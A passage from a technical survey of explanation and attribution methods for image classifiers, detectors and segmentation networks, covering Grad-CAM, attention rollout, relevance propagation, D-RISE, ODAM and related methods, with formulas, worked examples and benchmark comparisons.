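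Bilinear autoencoders allow a single unit to represent the whole circle. In the version by Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, each unit multiplies two weighted sums of the activations. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, also build units from several squared sums:

$$z_i = \sum_j c_{ij}\, (w_j \cdot h)^2$$

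With $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (0, 1)$ and both coefficients equal to 1, the unit's value is $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$ for every angle. The unit therefore detects that the object has an angle, and the position of $h$ in the plane gives the angle. Negative coefficients let a unit respond to one direction but not another. The shape that a unit responds to can be worked out from its weights, without example images.

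The decoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of activations rather than the activations themselves. These products are the same for $h$ and $-h$, so a bilinear unit cannot distinguish a pattern from its opposite. This is convenient if both represent the same concept, but misleading if they represent, say, light and dark.

Dooms and colleagues tested the method on Qwen 3.5, a language model. Units built from several squares reconstructed the activations better than units with only one. Among autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, individual units agreed by 15–50%, while the spaces spanned by all the units together agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity. The autoencoders thus found much the same structure but divided it into units differently, which may also partly explain why ordinary SAEs are unstable.

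It is still unknown whether bilinear units would improve explanations of vision networks. The two studies cover only language models, and Dooms and colleagues leave experiments that switch units off for future work.

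## Image classifiers: convolutional networks and vision transformers

The backbone of a classifier, the part that turns an image into features, determines which attribution methods can explain it. Grad-CAM needs feature maps whose positions correspond to places in the image. Attention rollout needs attention weights, which convolutional networks do not have. A method may also run on a network for which its assumptions are false.

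### Receptive fields and the enlarged map

When Grad-CAM enlarges a 7 × 7 grid of scores to the size of a 224 × 224 pixel image, each cell covers about 32 × 32 pixels. This method relies on each cell's activations reflecting the pixels beneath it.

The pixels that can influence a cell form its receptive field. Let $r$ be the width of the receptive field before a layer, $j$ the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions, and $k$ the width of the layer's filters. After the layer, the width is

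$$r' = r + (k - 1)\,j$$

The VGG-16 classifier begins with two layers of 3 × 3 filters, which widen the receptive field from 1 pixel to 3 and then 5. Each pooling layer halves the grid's width and height and doubles $j$, so later filters widen the field faster. A cell in the last convolutional layer corresponds to a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, but its receptive field is 196 pixels wide and covers most of the image.

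Some pixels within the receptive field influence the output more than others. In one dimension, two layers with the filter (1, 1, 1) combine five pixels with the weights 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, because the middle pixel reaches the output by three routes and each outermost pixel by only one. Grad-CAM's assumption can therefore be roughly right despite a large receptive field, depending on the weights the network has learned.

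Many convolutional classifiers, including the ResNet family, average each of the last feature maps over all its cells and compute the class score as a weighted sum of the averages. For these networks, Grad-CAM's values before ReLU add up to the class score, apart from a constant. The method therefore divides the score correctly among the cells, and the error arises only when we treat the cells as places in the image.

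### Testing one cell at a time

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested the assumption by searching for the pixels behind a single cell. They alter the image $\bar{x}$ in small steps that push all the activations $a_k$ of the cell towards zero:

$$\bar{x} \leftarrow \bar{x} - \eta\, \frac{\nabla}{\max |\nabla|}, \qquad \nabla = \frac{\partial \|a_k(\bar{x})\|_1}{\partial \bar{x}}$$

With $\eta = 1/255$, the pixel with the largest gradient moves by one brightness level per step, and the others move proportionally less. After 500 steps, the difference between the altered image and the original, slightly blurred, shows which pixels had to change. The researchers repeated this for the cells of a 7 × 7 grid.

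For a photograph of a bear, some cells of a ResNet101 depended on the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. Network depth appeared to affect which part of the image a cell drew on. In a face recognition network with 34 layers, each cell drew on a fairly fixed local area, but with 50 or 101 layers, cells in the top row drew on the centre of the face.

The example pictures show that the assumption can fail, but not how often, since there is no measurement of how far a cell's influential pixels usually lie from that cell. The method may also exaggerate the spread. When Zhang and Günther varied the number of steps for their class maps, using more than 300 changed little and mainly added background. Because the procedure comes from an adversarial attack, it can also suppress a cell by adding a disturbing pattern to pixels that contributed nothing to the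 original activation.

Their remedy, FAME, applies the same procedure to the class score, so it works with pixels throughout. They tested it on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The table also includes FullGradCAM, which combines gradients from all layers.

| Method | Overlap with the object's box | Damage from removing the top 10% of pixels | Damage from removing the top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 23.4% | 0.27 | 2.26 |
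| FullGradCAM | 33.1% | 0.25 | 2.29 |
| FAME | 29.1% | 0.43 | 2.17 |

FAME was much better than the other methods at finding the most important tenth of the pixels, but slightly worse when half of the image was missing. The removal test suits it because FAME selects pixels whose alteration efficiently lowers the class score. On pairs of faces, FAME took about six times as long as Grad-CAM. Zhang and Günther have not yet evaluated it on transformers.

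Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer, where the grid may be 56 × 56, takes less computation. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that the resulting maps are noisier and distinguish less well between classes, so it uses the deep map to guide the shallow one. *JAFAR* (2025) sharpens the features themselves, from 14 × 14 to 224 × 224, before computing Grad-CAM. This produces maps that follow objects more closely. However, sharpening does not undo the mixing in earlier layers, and a crisp outline may come from the edges in the photograph rather than from what the classifier used.

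### Measuring information in bits

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, introduced the information bottleneck method that Wang and colleagues later adapted to CLIP. In the original version for classifiers, a learned number $\lambda_i$ mixes each activation $R_i$ of a chosen layer with noise:

$$Z_i = \lambda_i R_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\, \varepsilon_i$$

The noise $\varepsilon_i$ has the same mean $\mu_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$ as the activation over many images, so later layers receive values in their usual range. The activation passes unchanged if $\lambda_i$ is 1 and is replaced by noise if $\lambda_i$ is 0.

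In principle, the method maximises $I(Y;Z) - \beta I(R;Z)$, where $Y$ is the class. Neither quantity is easy to compute, so in practice it minimises

$$-\ln p(y \mid Z) + \beta \sum_i K_i$$

The first term is small when the network still recognises the class $y$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the partly noisy activation and pure noise. If $u_i = (R_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which the activation differs from its mean, the divergence is

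$$K_i = -\ln(1 - \lambda_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - \lambda_i)^2 + \lambda_i^2 u_i^2 - 1\big]$$

Dividing by $\ln 2$ gives bits. The penalty for an activation two standard deviations above its mean is 0 bits at $\lambda = 0$, about 1.2 bits at 0.5 and 4.9 bits at 0.9. The optimisation therefore keeps an activation only if it helps the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

Schulz and colleagues start with $\lambda$ at about 0.993 everywhere and take ten optimisation steps, each with ten noise samples. They add up the bits over all feature maps at each position and enlarge the resulting map. In one photograph, monkeys' faces provided up to 3 bits per pixel, while a tree provided almost none.

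$K_i$ assumes that the activations are independent, so the total overestimates the information that passes. The network can therefore recognise the class without a position that scores zero, though it may still use that position when there is no noise. If a photograph shows two dogs, for example, one may be enough to recognise the class, and the map can omit the other. If $\beta$ is a hundred times the recommended value, the method discards everything and the probability of the correct class falls to zero.

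Overlapping receptive fields also limit this guarantee. It applies to positions in a layer, so information about a pixel beneath a position with zero bits can still reach the output through neighbouring positions whose receptive fields include that pixel.

Schulz and colleagues tested localisation by taking the n highest-scoring pixels, where n is the number of pixels in the object's box, and measuring the share that lay inside the box. On a ResNet-50, their method scored 62%, compared with 47% for Grad-CAM. Its advantage was much smaller when they removed parts of the image in order of importance, with a score of 0.572 compared with 0.565 for Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation. Part of the better localisation may come from inserting the noise into a middle layer of the network, where the grid is finer.

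Moving the noise to even earlier layers would reduce the need for enlargement, but the overestimate grows there. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021), a map that highlighted a broom in a deep layer of VGG-16 lost it as the researchers moved towards the input. Their method, InputIBA, therefore uses a deep layer to guide a mask on the pixels:

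1. Find the noisy activations $Z^*$ in a deep layer, as Schulz and colleagues do.
2. Find a pixel mask $\lambda_G$ such that the masked image produces a similar distribution of activations in that layer.
3. Learn a second pixel mask $\Lambda$ that preserves the prediction, using the first mask to determine how much each pixel costs.

In the third step, letting a pixel through carries no penalty if its $\lambda_G$ is 1, and the same penalty as in the formula for $K_i$ if its $\lambda_G$ is 0. The result therefore measures each pixel's information relative to what the deep layer needed, rather than on its own.

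InputIBA does not require the layer's positions to match places in the input, so it also works for text networks. It scored 0.476 on a measure of how much of a map's intensity lies inside the object's box, compared with 0.356 for the original method and 0.283 for Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation scored 0.421, even though it largely reproduces image features whether or not they matter to the prediction, so a high score is weak evidence that a map is faithful. InputIBA took 24 seconds per image.

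### Attention weights

For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a vision transformer typically has 196 patch embeddings. In many classifiers, the final embedding of the class token determines the prediction. In every layer, each position computes a query, a key and a value from its embedding. With these as the rows of the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ as the length of a query, the layer computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left( \frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} \right), \qquad O = AV$$

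The attention weights in each row of $A$ add up to 1, and each position receives the weighted average of all the values. A skip connection adds this average to the position's previous embedding. Several attention heads compute such averages in parallel. After one attention layer, any position can contain information from the whole image.

The class token's attention weights can be misleading as an explanation of a class score, because they leave out what each patch's value adds to that score. Suppose there are two patches, a cat with weight 0.8 and a dog with weight 0.2. Before weighting, the cat's value adds 5 to the "cat" score and nothing to "dog", while the dog's value adds 10 to "dog" and nothing to "cat". The "dog" score is 0.2 × 10 = 2, all of it from the dog patch. The attention map is the same for both classes, so it puts most of the weight on the cat even when it is used to explain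 the "dog" score.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) object in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that attention weights depend on queries and keys but leave out the values and all the other layers. The weights also have no sign, so a patch that counts against a class can look like evidence for it. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), a survey, likewise warns against equating attention with importance. Another problem is that a position in a deep layer no longer represents only its own patch.

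### Attention rollout

Attention rollout addresses the last problem by tracking how information mixes from layer to layer. With $A_L$ as the attention matrix of layer $L$, averaged over its heads, and $I$ as the identity matrix, the formula is

$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\, R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

The identity matrix represents the skip connection, and the map is the class token's row of the final matrix.

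Suppose that in the first layer, position 1 gives weight 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to position 2. Half of position 1's content comes through the skip connection, so rollout counts it as 60% patch 1 and 40% patch 2. If the class token attends only to itself in the first layer and only to position 1 in the second, rollout gives it scores of 0.3 for patch 1 and 0.2 for patch 2. The second layer's attention weights alone would have given patch 2 a score of zero.

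Rollout treats the softmax output as the share of information that passes and leaves out the values, so it still gives the same map for every class. It also assumes an equal split between attention and the skip connection, although one can be much larger than the other.

### Adding gradients and relevance

Chefer and colleagues make the map depend on the class. For each layer $b$, they compute the gradient $\nabla A_b$ of the class score with respect to the attention weights and the relevance $R_b$ of those weights. They multiply the two entry by entry, keep positive products, average over the heads, and combine the layers much as rollout does:

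$$\bar{A}_b = I + \mathrm{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big( \nabla A_b \odot R_b \big)^{+}$$

In the example, the gradient of the "dog" score with respect to the two attention weights is (0, 10), and the gradient of the "cat" score is (5, 0). So the "dog" map highlights only the second patch, and the "cat" map only the first.

Computing $R_b$ requires propagating relevance backwards through the product $AV$. The ordinary rule would pass the full relevance to each factor, doubling the total. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two parts so they sum to the original amount, which gives each factor half for an exact product. They take the relevance and gradient right after the softmax, so a layer's own map does not depend on how relevance passes back through that layer's softmax.

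The test of the method used ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, and the ImageNet validation set. The middle columns give the classifier's average accuracy, in percent, as pixels are removed.

| Method | Most important removed first (lower is better) | Least important removed first (higher is better) | Overlap with the object's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention | 24.0 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
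| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 41.5 | 40.8 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.0 | 54.2 | 62.0 |

The new method was best throughout, but rollout came fairly close even though it cannot distinguish between classes. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map that highlights whatever stands out does well. Combining layers also helped only modestly. Using only the last layer's gradient and relevance gave 18.0 and 52.4 in the two removal tests.

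Keeping only positive products hides evidence against the class. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) proposes BiCAM, which is meant to show evidence both for and against it. The paper removes patches in both orders and scores each method by the difference between the two areas under the curve. On ImageNet, BiCAM scored 0.382, a version of relevance propagation 0.340 and rollout 0.269.

### Relevance propagation through the softmax

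*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extends relevance propagation through the whole transformer, including the softmax. Earlier versions were often incomplete. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some applied the propagation rules inside the attention blocks but omitted the fully connected blocks between them.

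AttnLRP gives each factor in a product half of the relevance. In the example, the "dog" score of 2 splits into 1 for the attention weights and 1 for the values. Both amounts go to the second patch because the first patch contributed nothing.

For the softmax, AttnLRP uses a linear approximation around the actual input. If $q_j$ is the number that the softmax turns into the attention weight $A_j$, the rule works out to

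$$R_{q_j} = q_j \Big( R_{A_j} - A_j \sum_k R_{A_k} \Big)$$

Attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 can come from the inputs 1.39 and 0. The relevances of these inputs are 1.39 × (0 − 0.8) = −1.11 and 0. The negative value makes sense, because more attention to the cat would leave less for the dog. But the total relevance has changed from 1 to −1.11, so the scores no longer add up to the prediction.

*HiLRP* avoids this by treating the attention weights as constants. All the relevance then passes to the values, so the dog's value receives the full 2. In a test on real networks, this preserved 0.82 of the relevance, whereas the linear approximation preserved 0.29. Some relevance is still lost with constant weights because constants and stabilising terms elsewhere absorb it. On ViT-B, however, the linear approximation located objects better. It also addresses why the class token attended to the dog,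 which the constant-weight rule leaves out.

### The same methods on different backbones

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight backbones, using the same 1,000 ImageNet images. It ranked the methods by how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object's bounding box. The average correlation between the rankings for two backbones was only 0.35, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT was 0.17. A method's rank on a convolutional network is therefore a poor predictor of its rank on a transformer.

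The box test is lenient, because a random pixel hits the box 61% of the time. Another test measures the share of a map's intensity that lies within the object's exact outline. A uniform map would score 0.18 on this test. The table includes VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image.

| Backbone | Grad-CAM, peak in box | Grad-CAM, share on object | VarGrad, share on object |
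|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 (attention over the whole image) | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B (attention within windows) | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 (attention to a reduced grid) | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S (windows and a sparse global grid) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT (convolution and attention) | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 (linear attention) | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
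| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

A map can score perfectly in the box test with nearly half of its intensity off the object. Grad-CAM largely fails on the EfficientViT networks, which use linear attention, where a product that takes less computation replaces the softmax. *HiLRP*, which has the same lead author, attributes the failure to the lack of a final spatial feature map. But Nishankar and colleagues found a 7 × 7 map, the same resolution as Swin's. They suggest instead that linear attention mixes information across the whole image, and found that EfficientViT's final features varied about half as much across positions as Swin's.

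If so, this is a more extreme form of the failure that Zhang and Günther described in deep convolutional networks. Global mixing cannot be the whole explanation, because ViT-B/16 also mixes all patches, yet Grad-CAM's peak was in the box 93% of the time for that model. The backbones also differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters.

The good result on ViT-B/16 seems to contradict Chefer and colleagues, who found that Grad-CAM performed poorly on a similar network, but the two groups adapted the method differently. The class score depends only on the class token's final embedding, so the final patch embeddings receive no gradient and Grad-CAM cannot use them. Chefer and colleagues applied it to the last layer's attention, whereas Nishankar and colleagues applied it to the patch embeddings entering the last layer. A description of Grad-CAM on a vision transformer is therefore incomplete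 unless it names the layer.

Rollout and AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16, because the other backbones have no class token for rollout to follow and the published AttnLRP software has no rules for their kinds of attention. On ViT-B/16, rollout's peak was in the box 64% of the time, barely better than chance, while AttnLRP's was in the box 83% of the time. The comparison may disadvantage AttnLRP, because the researchers took absolute values of all maps, which counts evidence against the class as evidence for it. They could not rank the methods by faithfulness, because their main measure of it did not distinguish between them.

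*HiLRP* extends relevance propagation to most of these backbones by splitting them into four kinds of operation: linear maps, products of activations, normalisation or gating, and rearrangement. Each kind has one rule, so a new network built from the same operations needs no new derivation. On EfficientViT, the pixel that HiLRP scored highest fell on the object 97% of the time. A network that mixes patches in another way, such as a state-space model, would need a fifth rule.

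A missing rule can be hard to notice. Extending AttnLRP to five such backbones without the additional rules made the total relevance fall to exactly zero or grow several-fold, yet the maps still located objects well. A localisation test cannot detect this error, because a map whose scores add up to zero still has a highest-scoring pixel. Comparing the sum of the scores with the class score does reveal it.

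## Detection, segmentation and image restoration networks

Detectors, segmentation networks and restoration networks tie their outputs to particular places, so the target function has to select a box, a set of pixels or a patch. A map that highlights the same place can look more informative than it is, because the output already shows where the object is.

### Matching detections under random masks

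A detector first produces many proposals. Each has a box, a probability for every class and, in some detectors, an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. The detector then discards weak proposals and near-duplicates. Hiding part of the image changes the proposals, so an explanation method needs a rule for choosing which new proposal to compare with the original detection.

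Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, compare the original with all of them and keep the best match. Their method, D-RISE, scores the match between the original detection $t$ and a new proposal $j$ as a product:

$$s(t, j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \cdot \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|} \cdot O_j$$

The first factor, intersection over union (IoU), is the area that the boxes $L_t$ and $L_j$ share, divided by the area they cover together. The second is the cosine similarity of the class probabilities, and $O_j$ is the new proposal's objectness. D-RISE leaves out $O_j$ if the detector does not compute it. Each mask's weight is the highest product among all proposals, and the map is the weighted sum of the masks, as in RISE.

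Suppose a detector has found a dog. Under one mask, the best proposal has an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5, so the mask's weight, the product of the three, is 0.36. Under another mask, the box matches the original exactly, giving an overlap of 1, but the class scores shift towards "cat". The class similarity is now 0.4 and the objectness 0.9, so the weight is again 0.36. The map therefore shows which regions the detection as a whole depends on, but not whether a region affects the box or the class.

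With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN. The same masked runs are used to explain every detection in the image. Because the method needs only a box and a label to match, it can also produce a map for an object that the detector missed. For one undetected backpack, the map highlighted the straps, which suggests that the detector had picked up some evidence of the backpack.

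In the most informative test, Petsiuk and colleagues gave YOLOv3 a known cue by training it on photographs in which a blue dot always marked the top left corner of the box around a fire hydrant. When they moved the dot to an empty background, it could make the detector report a hydrant, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. When they moved it inside the hydrant's box, the predicted box became narrower. The detector also called a hydrant a bottle, but the cause is unclear because Petsiuk and colleagues attribute this error to the dot in one part of the paper and to the hydrant's bottle-like top in another.

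The automatic tests are less convincing. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, D-RISE was only slightly better than the gradient at finding pixels whose removal destroys the detection (0.044 against 0.046, lower is better). It was clearly better when pixels were restored (0.56 against 0.46). Both tests measured the product that D-RISE explains, while the gradient maps explained only the class probability.

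### Gradients for a single object

Grad-CAM tends to highlight every object of a class because it averages the gradient over all positions. Suppose a "person" feature map has the value 1 at the positions of two people, and the gradient of the left person's detection score is 0.8 at the left position and 0 at the right. The average gradient is 0.4, so the Grad-CAM map has the value 0.4 at both positions and highlights both people equally.

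ODAM, a method by Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, keeps the gradient at its position and only smooths it locally:

$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \Phi\Big( \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k} \Big) \odot A^k \Big)$$

Here $Y$ is any single output of one detection, and $\Phi$ is a Gaussian blur whose width depends on the size of the object. Without the blur, the map in the example is (0.8, 0), so only the left person remains.

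Since $Y$ can be the class score or one edge of the box, ODAM can explain classification and localisation separately, whereas D-RISE multiplies them into one score. In examples from FCOS, a detector that predicts each edge as a distance from a central point, the class score depended mainly on the middle of the object, and the box edges depended mainly on its extent. Because of the ReLU, the map for a box that is too small may omit the regions that pulled its edges inward.

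Zhao and Chan compared the methods on COCO, using objects that FCOS had located almost perfectly.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | D-RISE | ODAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score while removing top pixels (lower is better) | 92.8 | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| Score while restoring top pixels (higher is better) | 36.8 | 43.4 | 50.3 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box | 20.7% | 17.4% | 73.1% |
| Share of the map's intensity on objects that falls on the wrong ones | 77.0% | 71.0% | 34.8% |

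ODAM and D-RISE had almost equal results in the removal test, although their maps look very different. As in RELAX, random masking gives even irrelevant pixels a positive score, which may partly explain why only a low share of D-RISE's total score falls inside the box.

D-RISE did much worse on CrowdHuman, a collection of crowded scenes in which "person" is the only class. Its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the right person's box in 1.5% of cases, against 95.5% for ODAM. Zhao and Chan attribute this to the class probabilities, which no longer distinguish proposals. If a mask hides one person, a neighbour whose box has an overlap of 0.6 with that person's box can still give the mask a weight of nearly 0.6. If the neighbour were a dog, the class factor would bring the weight close to zero.

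ODAM took about 2 milliseconds per detection, while D-RISE took about 3 minutes per image. The gap narrows if a user wants to explain every object in a crowded image, because D-RISE can reuse its runs across objects, but ODAM is still much faster. However, ODAM needs access to the detector's gradients.

Zhao and Chan also trained detectors to give similar maps for proposals of the same object and different maps for different objects. This reduced the leakage onto neighbours in crowds from 56.9% to 51.3%, but worsened both the removal and the restoration score on COCO. They suggest that separating objects completely would mean not using context. Comparing the separated maps also helped to decide whether two overlapping boxes showed the same person, which raised the average precision of FCOS on CrowdHuman from 87.8 to 89.3.

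### Current detectors

Many newer detectors belong to the DETR family, which replaces the grid of proposals with a fixed set of learned object queries. Each query gathers information from the image through attention and predicts one object. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) explains each predicted object by combining its query's attention weights across the decoder's layers, which requires neither gradients nor masks.

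The table gives their results on COCO for DINO, a detector of this family that is unrelated to the DINOv2 encoder. The insertion columns measure how well the class score and the box recover as the top-ranked pixels are restored.

| Method | Insertion, class | Insertion, box | Deletion, class (lower is better) | Share in box | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.063 | 0.495 | 14% | 0.22 |
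| ODAM | 0.278 | 0.378 | 0.325 | 35% | 0.25 |
| D-RISE | 0.246 | 0.327 | 0.319 | 11% | 55.7 |
| Visual Precision Search | 0.281 | 0.287 | 0.317 | 25% | 118.3 |
| EIVE | 0.318 | 0.446 | 0.322 | 76% | 0.08 |

Apart from Grad-CAM, the methods hardly differ in the deletion test. EIVE does better in the insertion test and places a larger share of its map inside the box. That larger share is weak evidence, because a query that attends only to positions inside the box can still use background information that the encoder moved there. Attention weights also leave out the value vectors, as they do in classifiers.

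Visual Precision Search, by Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, targets detectors that take a text prompt, such as Grounding DINO. They argue that gradients locate evidence poorly in such networks because text and image features mix. Their method divides the image into about 100 regions and adds them one by one, always choosing the region that most increases

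$$F(S) = g(S) + 1 - g(V \setminus S)$$

$V$ is the set of all regions, and $g(S)$ is the highest product of box overlap and class score when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The second part is useful when detection requires two regions together, because hiding either one makes the detection fail, even though showing either one alone leaves $g(S)$ at zero.

On Grounding DINO, this search improved the insertion score by 23.7% over D-RISE on COCO. Some improvement is expected, since the search optimises almost exactly what insertion and deletion measure. Ranking 100 regions requires trying 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 sets, each with two runs of the detector, so *PhaseWin* (2026) proposes a more efficient search. This kind of search is perhaps most useful for explaining errors, because it can find a subset of the image on which a detector recognises an object that it misses in the full picture.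 The regions left out are then candidates for what caused the miss.

The ranking of methods can change between experiments. On ExDark, a set of photographs taken in poor light, Xiang and colleagues found that D-RISE beat ODAM in class insertion on both detectors they tested, for example by 0.367 to 0.301 on DETR. *PIEDet* (2026) reports the opposite order on ExDark, with 0.070 for D-RISE and 0.191 for ODAM.

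Explanation scores can change with the images even when the detector and explanation method stay the same. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) compared explanations on two sets of driving videos. The deletion score rose with the confidence of the original detection, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.82. A higher average score on one dataset may therefore partly reflect more confident detections, so comparisons should use detections of similar confidence. The two sets still differed after the researchers controlled for confidence.

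### Choosing the pixels in segmentation

A segmentation network gives every pixel a score for every class. Seg-Grad-CAM, by Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, adds up the scores $y^c_{ij}$ of class $c$ over a chosen set of pixels $M$ and applies Grad-CAM to the sum:

$$g = \sum_{(i,j) \in M} y^c_{ij}$$

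The set can be one pixel, one object or the whole image. To see what difference this makes, take a street scene with four positions: the body of the left car, its wheels, the road, and the body of a second car on the right. Three feature maps respond to bodywork, wheels and road surface:

$$b = (2, 0, 0, 2), \quad w = (0, 2, 0, 0), \quad r = (0, 0, 2, 0)$$

Suppose the "car" scores at the four positions are

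$$y_1 = b_1, \quad y_2 = w_2 + \tfrac{1}{2} r_3, \quad y_3 = -2 r_3, \quad y_4 = b_4$$

The road next to the wheels supports classifying the wheels as part of a car, but counts strongly against "car" at the road's own position. The table shows the maps for three pixel sets. The last column multiplies gradients and activations position by position, without averaging.

| Pixel set $M$ | Seg-Grad-CAM | Position by position |
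|---|---|---|
| One pixel, the left car's body | (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| One object, the left car | (0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5) | (2, 2, 1, 0) |
| Whole image | (1, 0.5, 0, 1) | (2, 2, 0, 2) |

The road appears in the map when the set contains only the left car's pixels and vanishes when it contains the whole image. For the whole image, the sum also includes the road's own "car" score, which outweighs the support for the wheels. The map therefore mixes the reasons for labelling some pixels "car" with the reasons for not labelling others that way. To explain why the left car is labelled "car", the set should contain only that car's pixels.

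Seg-Grad-CAM also highlights the right car in the first two rows, although the left car's scores do not depend on it. The chosen pixels determine only the weights of the feature maps, so the heatmap shows those features wherever they occur. Vinogradova and colleagues acknowledge that the heatmap can highlight areas that could not have influenced the chosen pixel. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) avoids this by weighting the feature maps position by position, as in the last column.

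Vinogradova and colleagues computed a map for the class "sky" using all the pixels of a real street scene. The map was strongest on a tree, and they suggest that trees help the network to recognise sky. However, the summed "sky" scores included those of the tree's own pixels, so the map may only show what raises those scores. Summing over only the sky pixels would separate the two explanations.

### Maps that repeat the mask

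The choice of layer can make a segmentation map circular. Many networks compute the final class score at each pixel as a weighted sum of the last feature maps at the same pixel, with weights $v_k$. The gradient is then $v_k$ at every pixel in $M$ and zero elsewhere. If $M$ contains $|M|$ of the $Z$ pixels, Grad-CAM's weights are $v_k |M| / Z$, and the map is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \frac{|M|}{Z} \sum_k v_k A^k \Big) = \frac{|M|}{Z}\, \mathrm{ReLU}(y^c)$$

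apart from a constant offset in the scores. This is the network's own score map with the negative values removed, whichever pixels the user selected. If the network marks a pixel as part of the object when its score is above zero, the map covers exactly the predicted mask. It would do so even if the network had found the object by means of a shadow beside it.

Vinogradova and colleagues saw this pattern in a U-Net, a common segmentation network with an encoder and a decoder. Their maps looked increasingly like the predicted mask from the middle of the network towards the output, and they found the middle layers more informative. Yet *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) sums the scores over the predicted polyp and uses the final decoder layer, and states that this ensures a focus on the polyp rather than on background artefacts. This setup almost guarantees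 a map focused on the polyp, so the map cannot show whether the network relied on an artefact.

Masking the input avoids the circularity because it measures the network's response to an actual change. The mask can hide only the object's surroundings, to test how much the network uses context, or it can change the object as well. *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (2024) allows changes to both and looks for a small region that is sufficient to preserve the segmentation.

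Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, compared gradients and masking on three segmentation networks. They hid the top-ranked 20% of pixels within an object and measured how far the average class probability fell there. Masking the cells of a 14 × 14 grid one at a time found the most influential pixels. The position-by-position gradient was the fastest method, and its maps changed least when they added noise or altered the brightness. Combining the two gave results in between. In the reverse test, which restores pixels, Seg-Grad-CAM did best, apparently because it favours broad maps.

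The masking method has an advantage in the first test because the method and the test measure nearly the same thing. The benchmark also counts it as a fault when hiding highlighted pixels outside the object changes the prediction. But if a network uses the road to recognise wheels, a faithful map should highlight the road, and hiding the road should change the prediction.

### Promptable segmentation

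Segment Anything (SAM) takes an image and a prompt, such as a point or a box, and returns a mask without using a fixed list of classes. *SAMRefiner* (2025) describes how SAM can return three masks for an ambiguous prompt, each with an estimate of its accuracy. For example, a click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person. A user must therefore choose which mask to explain, and whether to explain its pixel scores or its accuracy estimate. If the target is always the mask with the highest estimated accuracy, a small change to the image can switch the target to another mask, and the explanation then combines scores for different masks.

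The prompt is also part of the input. According to *Prompt Engineering in Segment Anything Model* (2025), moving a point slightly can change the mask drastically, and users often cannot foresee when this will happen. A gradient with respect to the point's position would miss such a jump unless the point lay right beside it. Running the network with several nearby points is a simple way to check whether an explanation for one of them applies more widely.

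Some segmentation networks take annotated example images as the prompt. *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (2025) computes attribution maps on these examples and shows them on a common scale, so a user can see which example contributed most. Strong attribution in an example's background indicates that the network matched the context rather than the object, in which case the user can replace that example.

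Researchers also use SAM to improve explanations of other networks. *SAM-Sode* (2026) uses SAM 3 to turn a bacteria detector's scattered attribution points into coherent, object-shaped regions, and reports that the result agrees better with experts' intuition. But the outlines come from SAM 3, so their cleaner shape is not evidence of what the detector used. Caution is also needed because pixels within one such region can have opposite effects on the network being explained (*Less is More*, 2025).

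### Local attribution maps for super-resolution

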